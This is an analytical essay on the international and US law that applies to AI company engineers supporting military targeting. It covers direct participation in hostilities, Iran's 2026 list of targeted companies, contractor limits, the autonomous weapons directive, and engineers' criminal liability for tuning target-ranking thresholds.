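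Someone who interprets an AI system's outputs during a strike is almost certainly directly participating in hostilities. Melzer's examples of direct participation include analysing tactical intelligence, passing it to attacking forces, and assisting troops in a specific operation. An engineer who tells an officer that a detected object is a launcher and that smoke explains the low confidence score has helped to identify a target.

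If the engineer says that the detection is unreliable and the commander calls off the strike, the advice harms no enemy. Since Melzer judges each act separately, it seems to fall below the threshold of harm. But the enemy cannot hear the conversation, and may reasonably expect an adviser on a strike call to confirm some targets as well as question others. An engineer who joins the call only to prevent mistakes therefore can't count on keeping protection from attack.

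A safety researcher who reads last week's prompts for signs of unlawful surveillance neither harms the enemy nor intends to, even if some of the prompts led to deaths. The case that the researcher is protected from attack weakens if he or she watches live traffic and sends corrections to the targeting team. Under the Army's old standard for technical advisers, an enemy could also argue that daily work to make a targeting system more reliable makes it more effective.

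### Does being critical make someone a target?

Schmitt's 2004 paper suggests judging an act by how critical it is to the direct use of violence against the enemy. Intelligence that locates a moving target is critical to a strike, while an estimate of a country's long-term intentions is not. In cases between these extremes, Schmitt leans towards finding direct participation. He argues that soldiers will lose respect for the law if it shields people who are plainly helping to kill them, and that a broad rule protects civilians as a whole by giving them a reason to stay away from the fighting.

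Melzer argues that whether a contribution is indispensable does not determine whether someone takes a direct part in hostilities. An army cannot fight without food and ammunition, yet farmers and factory workers keep their protection from attack. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the others would have managed alone. By the same reasoning, each of four engineers on a strike call takes a direct part, even if any one of them could have given the answer. Schmitt reads the treaty's official commentary as seeming to require that the harm would not have happened without the act. Taken strictly, that could leave a redundant engineer protected, so Schmitt's approach does not always cover more people than Melzer's.

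The disagreement had practical consequences in 2025, when Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists during Operation Rising Lion. *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), an analysis by the legal scholar Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon on Völkerrechtsblog, recounts that Schmitt thought such scientists might qualify as targets because of the importance of their work. Keskin Kalyon writes that most lawyers would protect them unless they were part of a specific military operation. The Red Cross's experts had generally taken the same view of weapons scientists, although some had doubts about extreme cases such as the nuclear experts of the Second World War.

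An enemy could call many AI company employees critical, such as the few who understand a model that the Pentagon has just adopted. If importance alone made people targets, those employees would become targets because the Pentagon had adopted the model faster than it could train its own people. Melzer worries, as does Keskin Kalyon, that attackers would apply such a test to suit themselves. The danger is especially great with software companies, since an outsider would have to guess from job titles who is critical.

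Melzer's position leads to the awkward result that an engineer whose default ranking influences thousands of strikes may keep protection from attack, while a colleague who answers one question during one strike loses it. This would be absurd if losing protection were a punishment, but Melzer insists that the loss follows from military necessity in the conduct of hostilities. An employee can be safe from lawful attack and still bear much of the moral or criminal responsibility for what happens.

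Keskin Kalyon seeks a middle position on Palantir, under which most employees keep their protection, including human resources staff, data scientists on general intelligence work and engineers on the company's general AI infrastructure, but people who supply tactical information for specific operations do not. Keskin Kalyon also makes the contested argument that an engineer who helps operate Maven in the campaign against Iran may be directly participating in hostilities even without knowing when or where any strike will happen, because the campaign itself can count as the predetermined operation. The argument relies on a remark by Melzer that someone who trains fighters for an attack need not know its exact time or place.

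This seems to stretch the remark too far. Melzer's trainer prepares people for a particular attack that someone has already decided on. The campaign against Iran, with its 13,000 strikes, was nearly the whole war. Counting all of it as one operation would leave little meaning in the requirement that the operation be concrete and tactical.

Better guidance may take a while. The Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy is drafting the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* to explain how existing law applies to military AI. The drafters started in January 2025 and expect to continue into 2027. Schmitt is one of the two professors leading the project.

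### How long the exposure lasts, and whether distance helps

Under the Red Cross's interpretation, a civilian loses protection from attack only during a specific hostile act, including travel to and from it and any preparation that forms part of it. Someone who joins a strike call from home does not travel, so they should lose protection for little longer than the call. If an engineer helped with three strikes a week for twenty minutes each, the enemy could lawfully attack that engineer for about one hour a week.

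Critics call this a revolving door, because a person can fight, go home to safety and come back to fight again. Schmitt asks whether a contractor's participation is supposed to end with the working day. He argues that a civilian who has joined the fighting remains a target until they clearly leave it, either by not taking part for a long period or by definitely withdrawing in some way. Under the Pentagon's Manual, people with a pattern of taking part likewise have no protection in the intervals. Israel's Supreme Court took a middle position, under which someone who takes part sporadically regains protection but someone who rests briefly between attacks in a chain does not.

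On the broader readings, the engineer with three calls a week might be a lawful target all week, not only during the calls. It would also be hard to stop being a target. Hathaway and colleagues point out that it is far from clear how civilians can tell the enemy they have stopped participating, and that the message itself could draw an attack. An engineer who moved from the strike cell to the company's billing team would have no recognised way to tell the enemy about the change.

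Being far from the battlefield does not protect civilians from attack if they take a direct part in hostilities. Melzer treats closeness in space or time as at most an indication of direct participation, since people can direct missiles and drones from far away, while an army cook at the front takes no direct part. Schmitt writes that civilians on another continent who are essential to a mission participate as much as those beside the battlefield. An engineer in California who interprets AI outputs during a strike in Iran could therefore be a lawful target in California.

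The law also limits where the enemy may carry out such an attack. The United States was a party to the war with Iran, so neutrality did not protect its territory. An engineer working from a neutral country raises harder questions, which Keskin Kalyon does not address because it considers only employees in states that are already fighting. In either place, an attacker would have to weigh the harm to civilian neighbours against the military advantage of killing one software engineer. In a block of flats, that harm alone could easily make the attack unlawful.

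### Iran's list of companies

On 31 March 2026 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps named eighteen companies as legitimate targets. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists them as Apple, Boeing, Cisco, Dell, G42, GE, Google, HP, IBM, Intel, JP Morgan, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir, Spire Solutions and Tesla. G42 is from Abu Dhabi and Spire Solutions from Dubai, according to Quartz, and JP Morgan is a bank, though news reports often described the group as American technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, although US forces were using Anthropic's Claude in the war.

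The Guard Corps called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". It told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometre to evacuate. It said it would destroy a company's facility for every assassination in Iran, starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April. The threat appeared to be aimed at sites in the Middle East rather than the United States. It was credible because Iranian drones had struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March.

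The list does not make the companies' employees lawful targets. Civilians lose protection through their own acts, by taking a direct part in hostilities, and merely working for Intel is not direct participation. Schmitt favours a broad test, but says that employment by a particular firm should generally not be enough. Even a firm hired only to fight would employ cooks and personnel managers who do not fight. The warning to employees does not make them targets either. Attackers should warn civilians when circumstances permit, but civilians who stay at work after a warning keep their protection.

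The claim is stronger for some buildings, such as a data centre that runs Maven during a campaign, which might count as a military objective. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) takes this possibility seriously for the Amazon sites but finds no public evidence that they supported military work. An attacker without enough information has to treat the site as civilian. Proportionality also applies, and outages in banking, payments, transport and food delivery followed the strikes on Amazon.

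Iran's announcement offered no such assessment for any site. It also tied the attacks to assassinations, but an assassination in Tehran does not increase the military value of a Tesla office in Dubai. Palantir is the most plausible name on the list, given reports that US forces used its software to identify targets. Some of its engineers may well have been lawful targets during particular strikes. That would not justify an attack on a Palantir sales office, or on an engineer whose only work was for hospitals.

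The Pentagon's reading of the law makes Iran's position somewhat easier to defend. Iran could not use it to justify attacking all the employees of eighteen companies, but an Iranian lawyer could quote the US Army's teaching text to justify attacking a technical adviser who works with targeting staff every day.

### Whether better oversight means more danger

Closer involvement often increases an employee's legal exposure. An engineer on a strike call can point out that a video feed is ten minutes late while the commander can still delay the strike, but the engineer is also helping with a specific attack. A safety researcher who reads the logs the next morning keeps protection from attack but is too late to help anyone the strike has harmed. Schmitt defends a broad rule on when civilians lose protection partly because it encourages them to keep their distance, but employees who keep their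 distance from strike decisions cannot catch mistakes in time.

Whether an employee may be attacked also depends on the power they hold. A researcher who suspends a customer's access to a model after finding misuse takes no direct part in hostilities, because the suspension doesn't harm the enemy. The answer changes if every strike needs the researcher's approval. Schmitt counts civilian leaders who approve tactical operations as direct participants, and the same reasoning would cover a researcher who clears strikes one by one. Approval of every strike is the strongest check a company could ask for, but it would make the company's own safety staff lawful targets, with no combatant privilege if the enemy captured them.

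Armed forces can avoid some of this by how they divide the work. Company engineers could test the ranking before a campaign, teach officers how the model tends to fail, and examine the results each day, while soldiers interpret the outputs during strikes. General training is normally indirect participation, and the soldiers have combatant privilege. Replacing the engineers with the government's own civilian specialists would not have the same effect, because the Red Cross applies the same tests to them. However, a soldier with a few weeks' training may miss something the engineer would have noticed.

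Hathaway and colleagues advise that a state that invites civilian volunteers to take part in a war should tell them what they are risking. The same advice applies if a military wants company staff on the call. Embedded engineers would need to know before they leave home whether officers may consult them during strikes, whether they will carry the identity card that supports a claim to prisoner-of-war status, and which countries they should avoid afterwards.

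## Which decisions US rules allow a contractor to make

US rules would not let a contractor approve strikes, a role that would also make a company researcher a lawful target. The rules reserve "inherently governmental functions" for government personnel, and ordering an attack is one of the clearest examples. Contractors may gather information, prepare options and run the software that presents them to the commander. The rules are much vaguer about how far that preparation can go before it amounts to making the decision.

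### Where the ban comes from

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees have to perform it. The definition covers work that requires discretion in applying government authority or value judgments in making government decisions. Examples include taking military action and making decisions that significantly affect the life, liberty or property of private persons. The definition excludes gathering information for officials and giving them advice or recommendations.

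Subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, uses this definition to ban hiring contractors for such functions. Its examples include commanding military forces and directing intelligence operations. In 2011 the White House's procurement office issued Policy Letter 11-01, which also lists combat and adds a test for unlisted cases. Under this test, a contractor may make a choice that commits the government to one of several possible courses of action only if existing guidance limits the choice to an acceptable range and officials supervise it, with final approval where necessary. Contractors may also develop options, or carry out the one officials have picked, as long as officials can override them.

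Two Pentagon instructions apply these ideas to war. Instruction 1100.22, which divides work among soldiers, civil servants and contractors, reserves combat for the military because it involves sovereign authority and wide discretion over people's lives. It allows contractors to give technical advice on operating weapon systems, even in direct support of combat, if this involves no such discretion. Instruction 3020.41 allows contractors who support military operations to maintain equipment, run communications and transport munitions, but still bars them from inherently governmental functions.

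The Trump administration is rewriting the FAR, which makes it harder to establish which text applies in late 2026. Agencies already use the new wording through class deviations (agency-wide departures from the printed regulation) while the formal rulemaking continues, according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026). The rules proposed on 23 June 2026 cover Part 7 and Part 37 (service contracts), according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). Comments closed a month later, and the proposals gave no date for final rules. Until final rules are issued, subpart 7.5 stays in the printed code while contracting officers work from their agency's deviation.

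Only Congress can change the 1998 definition, so it is more secure than Policy Letter 11-01, which is guidance and easier to withdraw. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a broad rollback of non-statutory procurement requirements. Both Pentagon instructions were still on the Department of Defense's official list in October 2025.

### When officers nearly always take the advice

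In the warehouse example, the choice between the jet and the drone belongs to the commander. An engineer who explains why the software gave the truck a low confidence score is giving technical advice. The default order in which Maven lists the weapons is harder to classify. Ranking them by speed means deciding how much extra danger to the people in the houses is acceptable to save twenty minutes, which looks like a value judgment made for the government. If so, the command should choose the order and the engineer should only enter it. Public accounts of Maven do not show who chooses it.

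The law puts responsibility for a decision on the person who makes it, however much that person relied on others. In August 2009, a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan was twenty hours into a firefight when its snipers reported enemy movement. The machine-gun team confirmed it, and radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in. The platoon leader authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, the platoon leader, Ramos (2026), recalls immediately telling the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

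Every input supported the same decision, so Ramos had little reason to decide differently. The advice largely settled the outcome, although nobody would say that the snipers had commanded the platoon. Ramos thinks AI could have helped that day by flagging contradictions between the sources, but still wants a human to make the decision. The same software could also make the problem worse if it merged the snipers' report, the machine-gunners' report and the intercepts into one confident sentence, because the officer might not notice that two of them rested on the same mistaken sighting.

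Policy Letter 11-01 relies heavily on whether officials have the power to override a contractor, but an officer with only seconds for each decision will seldom use it. The letter does recognise the danger that a contractor's work may be so extensive, or so close to the finished product, that it pre-empts the official's judgment. It also tells agencies to give extra scrutiny to work "closely associated" with governmental functions. Tuning a target-ranking tool seems to belong in that category.

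Officers exercising real judgment would still accept nearly everything from a very good tool, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show that they have stopped deciding. A better test is whether they reject the tool's mistakes. If 95 of 100 recommendations are sound and the officer accepts all 100, the officer has caught none of the five errors. The contracting rules don't require anyone to measure how many errors officers catch, and the Pentagon has long accepted contractors in roles close to those reserved for government personnel, including interrogators and imagery analysts.

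### Who can give the engineer instructions

An engineer's duties come from the company's contract with the government. Only a contracting officer, an official with written authority to bind the government, can change the contract's terms. That officer usually appoints a representative to check the work on site, but the representative can't add tasks outside the contract. The company supervises its own employees. A commander can impose security and safety rules on contractors who accompany the force and can send an engineer off the base, but has no general power to command contractor employees.

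Before the overhaul, FAR Part 37 also restricted "personal services" contracts, under which government officers continuously supervise a contractor's staff as if they were government employees. Agencies need statutory permission for these contracts. An engineer who works beside the same major for six months and takes daily tasks from that major can end up in this arrangement without anyone planning it.

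Suppose that at 2 a.m. a colonel at Central Command wants the confidence threshold for launchers lowered. If the contract covers tuning, the engineer can make the change. If it doesn't, the colonel has to go through the contracting officer, who may be in Washington, and the company may decline or ask for more money. A soldier who refuses a lawful order risks a court-martial, whereas an engineer's refusal mainly puts their job at risk and exposes the company to a breach-of-contract dispute. That gives the engineer some room to object. Most engineers would probably make the change and deal with the paperwork later, though, especially if rockets were landing.

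On the operations floor, an AI company's engineer may tell officers that a video feed is ten minutes late, explain how the model tends to fail, or restart a server. The engineer may not choose the target, order an artillery unit to fire, or take charge of the soldiers at the consoles. If a busy officer calls across the room, "Approve that one for me", the engineer should refuse, because transmitting a fire order is part of the attack even when an officer has made the decision.

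OpenAI's 2025 award was an other transaction agreement, a type of deal the FAR doesn't govern. The FAR's ban on contracting out governmental functions therefore doesn't apply directly, and neither do its standard rules on supervision and disputes. Tillipman writes that the guardrails in such a deal are whatever the parties negotiate, within the limits of federal law. An agreements officer takes the place of the contracting officer.

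The Pentagon still could not use an other transaction agreement to put an OpenAI engineer in command of a strike. Instruction 1100.22 governs how the department staffs its own work under any kind of agreement, and military command requires a commission or appointment, which a supplier cannot confer. But the instruction binds the department rather than the company, and the department can revise it without asking Congress. Two engineers at neighbouring desks might also work under different rules. If Palantir holds an ordinary FAR contract, the standard clauses apply to its engineer, while the OpenAI engineer's limits depend on an agreement whose oversight section the government has redacted.

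### Whose judgment the autonomous weapons directive protects

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let "commanders and operators" exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Department personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using the AI. The policy section gives the supplier's judgment no role in the use of force. It doesn't say that an operator must be a soldier, but the workforce rules reserve combat for the military.

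Company engineers can contribute earlier. The directive requires realistic testing against an adversary who adapts, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a similar group of three must approve them again before they enter service. An engineer who found that a model confused launchers with delivery vans could give those officials a good reason to withhold approval.

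The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances. A ship's missile defense system may have seconds to react and few civilians nearby, while a strike in a town may allow more time but endanger more civilians. The flexibility is sensible, but it makes the standard hard for an outsider to enforce.

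The directive exempts cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. In the warehouse example, a person selects the truck, so no weapon selects its own target, and the software that ranked the weapons may fall outside the directive. Just Security notes that AI already advises on or automates steps that come before anyone aims a weapon, and that the present definitions fit those steps poorly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system. That would bring much of what forward-deployed engineers build under weapons rules, but it would not give the engineers a say in strikes.

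On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rushed revision, asking what would happen if it compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

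On 13 August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version of the directive. The Pentagon may have replaced it since, but the 2023 text is the best available guide. OpenAI has said its contract ties the use of its models to laws and policies as they stood when it signed. Even if a new directive is looser, the company may therefore be able to argue that the 2023 standard still governs its models. Tillipman points out that the public can't assess how this provision would work without the full agreement.

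### What Altman told OpenAI's staff

On 3 March 2026, three days after OpenAI had presented its cleared employees as a safeguard, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a staff meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether military actions were good or bad ideas, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. Altman also said that employees might approve of the strikes on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to an ABC report carried in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to comment to NDTV, but they agree with each other and with the rules on contractors.

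So "in the loop" can't mean that OpenAI's employees approve strikes, and it can't really mean that they can veto individual strikes either. Deciding not to attack is also a decision about the use of force, and an engineer who could forbid the attack on the warehouse would be choosing between courses of action on the government's behalf.

Altman's distinction leaves employees more influence than it might seem to. "The video is ten minutes old" and "The summary has left out the houses" are technical statements, but either could stop a strike because the commander has a duty to verify the target. If the commander hears about the houses and judges the expected harm acceptable, though, the engineer can't insist. Any further objection is an opinion on a military action, which the Pentagon has said it doesn't want.

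When a classifier blocks a prompt, OpenAI is declining to provide a service, much as a manufacturer might sell trucks with a speed limiter. No OpenAI employee is exercising government authority. The safety stack could therefore act as a kind of veto, which safety researchers influence by choosing what categories to block. Tillipman considers it possibly the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it can work before the harm occurs, but sees no settled answer on whether the stack or the "any lawful use" standard prevails when the stack blocks something lawful.

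NSPM-11 has since made the administration's preference clearer. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The approval requirement could apply to modifications alone or to the whole list. It also isn't clear whether a classifier that rejects one prompt "prevents use" of the system. OpenAI promised to update its classifiers itself, but a safety researcher who wants to tighten one after finding misuse may now need the customer's permission if the change is material.

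The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. At the staff meeting, Altman said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government willing to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If the government tolerates OpenAI's safeguards because its models are good, those safeguards will be weaker whenever a competitor's models are as good.

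### Should a company be able to say no?

The case for keeping company staff out of these decisions is strong. Voters can remove a president who starts a bad war, Congress can refuse to fund it, and a commander can lose a career over a reckless strike. An engineer answers to a manager and, through the company, to investors. If an Anthropic engineer could block a strike, engineers at Palantir and xAI would have an equal claim to that power, and might use it to block a ceasefire-monitoring mission or the defence of an ally.

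Shoker's *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* reaches a similar conclusion, though Shoker is much more critical of the Pentagon. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, and argues that democracy can't survive on the goodwill of rich chief executives. Shoker says companies keep their military policies vague to preserve their options. Giving companies a veto would hand control over the use of force to people who can change those policies whenever they like.

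If that argument is right, it also undermines OpenAI's claim that embedded staff provide assurance. The company can't tell the public that its people will help prevent misuse and then rely on their lack of authority when a strike goes wrong. Under an any-lawful-use contract, what counts as misuse depends on what the law allows, and Tillipman calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". If an employee thinks a surveillance request is illegal but military colleagues have a legal opinion that it isn't, the employee's expertise in the model doesn't give them standing to settle the question.

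The democratic argument supports leaving decisions on force with officials, but it doesn't support hiding how they make those decisions. Bilateral contracts get little public debate and bind only their signatories, and voters can't judge an oversight arrangement that the government has redacted. Embedded employees could serve democratic control quite well without a veto if they had a duty to report what they found to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but no published term gives them such a duty.

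### Putting the executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army tried another way to bring in technology company staff, commissioning four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. They kept their civilian careers and each advise the Army part-time, for roughly 120 hours a year, in a unit called Detachment 201.

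A commission removes the main legal obstacle that an embedded employee faces, because an officer on duty is part of the government and can exercise its authority within an assigned role. The officer receives orders through the chain of command, can give orders to subordinates, and is subject to military discipline, including court-martial. An officer serving with the armed forces also has combatant privilege, which a contractor lacks. But rank alone gives no authority over strikes. For example, a lieutenant colonel whose role is to advise on recruiting software has no power to approve a target.

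Most of this applies only while the executives are on duty. At 120 hours a year, they spend about three working weeks in uniform and the rest at companies that sell to the Pentagon or may wish to. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars officers from taking part in specific matters that affect their own finances, so Sankar should stay out of a decision on a Palantir contract. Recusal is less help with general advice. An officer who persuades the Army to buy commercial data platforms instead of building its own could benefit Palantir without taking part in a decision on its contracts. The executives may also learn which problems worry commanders most and take that knowledge back to their companies.

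An Army commission would be a poor check on the military's use of AI, and Detachment 201 was not meant as one. OpenAI could ask the Army to commission an OpenAI safety researcher and assign that person to review strikes. If the commander delegated the power, the researcher could then lawfully reject a strike. But the researcher would be acting as an Army officer under a commander's orders and would have no authority to enforce OpenAI's red lines.

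NSPM-11 ordered work to begin by early October 2026 on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. The memorandum doesn't specify whether the reserve's members would serve as officers, temporary civil servants or contractors, so it leaves open which decisions they could make.

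## Criminal responsibility of employees, commanders and states

Suppose that during a campaign, Maven ranks buildings by how likely they are to store rockets. The ranking counts visits by military trucks that the vision model detects with at least 80 per cent confidence. A colonel wants more targets, and a Palantir engineer at a US headquarters in the Gulf lowers the threshold to 60. Some delivery vans now count as military trucks, and a bakery that loads its vans at night rises from 140th on the list to sixth. An officer looks at the entry for forty seconds and approves a strike. The strike kills fourteen people, most of them in the flats above the bakery.

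In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that whoever sets the thresholds in a targeting system is in effect taking part in targeting, however far away they are. They quote a source on Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The source said the numbers changed all the time because they depended on "where you set the bar". Whether an engineer who sets a threshold has committed a crime depends mostly on what the engineer knew, and partly on whether the officer using the system committed one.

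### The officer's forty seconds

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. An officer who attacks a bakery, sincerely believing it is a rocket store, commits neither crime. Scharf and Bazzy say the issue is then whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake of fact. Article 32 of the treaty is more lenient, because it excuses even a careless mistake if the mistake means the officer had no criminal intent.

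Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. The person must mean to cause a consequence such as civilian deaths, or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have read as virtual certainty. An officer who knows that three in ten entries on the new list are wrong is still far from certain that the bakery's entry is wrong. But an officer who approves a hundred such entries can be practically certain that some of the targets are civilian, and it is unclear whether knowledge about the whole batch would count.

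Customary law may be stricter. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of a general who besieged Sarajevo, that recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though negligence is not. Under that standard, the officer would risk conviction if they knew about the three-in-ten error rate and approved the strike anyway. An officer who never asked about it was probably only negligent.

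Under US military law, a court-martial can convict a soldier for negligence, on a charge of negligent homicide or dereliction of duty, but these cases are rare after mistaken strikes. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul after analysts misidentified an aid worker's car, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

### When the engineer becomes an accomplice

An engineer can be an accomplice only if someone else commits a crime. If an officer orders a strike on a bakery because of an honest mistake, there is usually no war crime for the engineer to have assisted. But an engineer who deliberately moved the bakery up the target list to get its owner killed would be guilty even if the officer was innocent, because the Rome Statute covers committing a crime through another person.

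Most engineers will not come close to that. The harder case is an engineer who keeps the officers' software running while they commit crimes. Suppose the officers know that families live above the shop, expect only a trivial military gain, and strike anyway. Under customary law, a person aids and abets a crime by giving help that has a substantial effect on it, knowing that the help assists the crime, even if they don't want the crime to happen. Under some tribunal judgments, it is enough to be aware that one of several crimes will probably follow.

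For a time the Yugoslavia tribunal also required that the help be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Its appeals judges acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the former head of the Yugoslav army, in 2013 because this had not been proved. Another panel of the same court rejected the requirement a year later. The disagreement matters to engineers because a ranking tool is used for both lawful and unlawful strikes and is hardly ever directed specifically at the unlawful ones.

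Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute is narrower than customary international law because the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The engineer who lowered the threshold to satisfy a colonel, or to keep a contract, probably lacked that purpose. Prosecutors could instead use Article 25(3)(d), which covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose, if the contributor aims to further the group's criminal activity or knows that the group intends to commit the crime.

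Scharf and Bazzy base their proposal on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga under that paragraph. Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, had supplied weapons and support for a massacre in the village of Bogoro without carrying out the killings. Scharf and Bazzy would call the targeting software a "digital co-perpetrator" and treat people, including programmers and procurement officers, as accessories if they knowingly contribute to a high-risk system.

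The comparison with Katanga works if a targeting cell has decided to kill civilians and the engineer knows it, but not in the bakery example. Katanga knew what the militia intended to do to Bogoro, while an engineer who knows that software makes mistakes doesn't know that anyone intends a crime. Scharf and Bazzy would also hold people responsible if they "should have known" that they were enabling a system without safeguards. That may be a good rule, but it is a negligence standard, which Article 25 doesn't provide for.

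They hope their approach would stop developers from avoiding knowledge of how their systems work. Present law tends to encourage that avoidance. An engineer who measures the false-alarm rate, learns that officers are ignoring it and keeps tuning the list is in more legal danger than one who never checked. Embedded employees who do check would be the most useful as a safeguard, so they need a way to report the problem and stop helping.

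Several advocacy groups think AI company staff are already exposed to criminal liability. The Abolitionist Law Center's *Investigating Domestic Conduct Fueling War Crimes Abroad* describes a brief that four of them filed on 13 March 2026 in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The brief alleged that US forces were using Claude to commit war crimes in Iran. In *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*, Batt (2026) writes that Anthropic employees could face prosecution in American, foreign or international courts because soldiers were approving AI-generated targets without proper review. If soldiers did so systematically, their failure to take precautions could well be unlawful. But Batt doesn't show what any employee knew or intended, and a criminal court would need proof of both.

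A prosecutor would also have to show what the employee could change. According to Batt, the Pentagon told the court that developers keep "privileged access" to their deployed models for constant tuning, while Anthropic denied that it could alter a model after deployment. If Anthropic is right, the person who changes a threshold during a campaign is much more likely to work for the integrator.

The ICC could hear few of these cases. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so for a strike in Iran the court would need Iran's consent or a UN Security Council referral. It could still try a British engineer, because Britain is a member and the court has jurisdiction over members' nationals wherever they act.

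### The American statutes

The War Crimes Act, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who commits a war crime inside or outside the United States. Since January 2023, American courts have had jurisdiction if any part of the offence happens in the country, if the victim or offender is a US national, permanent resident or service member, or if the offender is present in the country. The Act applies equally to an engineer who tunes the ranking from California and one who does so in the Gulf. The maximum penalty is death if a victim dies.

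But the Act takes its list of crimes from particular treaties, and that list is poorly suited to bombing. For a war between states, it covers grave breaches of the 1949 Geneva Conventions and violations of four articles of the 1907 Hague Regulations. The Conventions' grave breach of wilful killing mainly protects people in the enemy's hands, such as prisoners, rather than people under bombardment. Hague Article 25 forbids bombarding undefended towns and buildings, but lawyers have traditionally taken "undefended" to mean open for enemy troops to enter and occupy. A bakery deep inside Iran does not meet that definition. The 1977 protocol directly addresses attacks on civilians, but the United States never joined it.

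In a conflict with an armed group, the Act covers murder of people who take no active part in hostilities. That offence generally requires an intentional killing, and the Act excludes collateral damage and deaths "incident to a lawful attack". This exclusion covers only the offences that apply in conflicts with armed groups, so it doesn't apply in a war with Iran.

The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) allows ordinary federal courts to try people who work for or accompany the armed forces abroad for conduct that would be punishable by more than a year in prison if it occurred on US federal territory. This covers ordinary crimes, including involuntary manslaughter, for which gross negligence can be enough. If the engineer skipped every test and ignored a warning that the model confused vans with trucks, a manslaughter charge would be conceivable. The prosecutor would still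 have to show that the killing was unlawful and that the engineer caused it, even though the officer made a decision in between.

According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2018), MEJA covers employees of contractors and subcontractors only if they are present or living outside the United States because of the job and are not nationals or ordinary residents of the host country. For a civilian agency's contractors, the work must also support the Pentagon's mission overseas, so an engineer posted abroad with such an agency may fall outside MEJA. The Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act* describes bills to cover more government contractors abroad, which lapsed in Congress.

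Courts-martial can sometimes try civilians too. Article 2(a)(10) of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, covers people "serving with or accompanying an armed force in the field" during a declared war or a contingency operation. The leading modern case is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *U.S. v. Ali* (2012). Alaa Ali, an Iraqi-Canadian contractor for the company L3, interpreted for an American military police squad in Iraq. In 2008, after a fight with another interpreter, he pleaded guilty to wrongfully taking a soldier's knife, lying about it and trying to obstruct the investigation. According to JURIST's *Civilian appeals conviction by US military court* (2011), this was the first conviction of a civilian under military law since the Vietnam War.

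L3's site manager was formally Ali's supervisor, but the squad leader gave him daily orders, and Ali went on every mission. The court found that Ali was accompanying the force "in the field", which it interpreted as an area of actual fighting. L3 had dismissed Ali before the trial, but the court held that this didn't end military jurisdiction. An AI company's engineer could therefore still face a court-martial after being fired.

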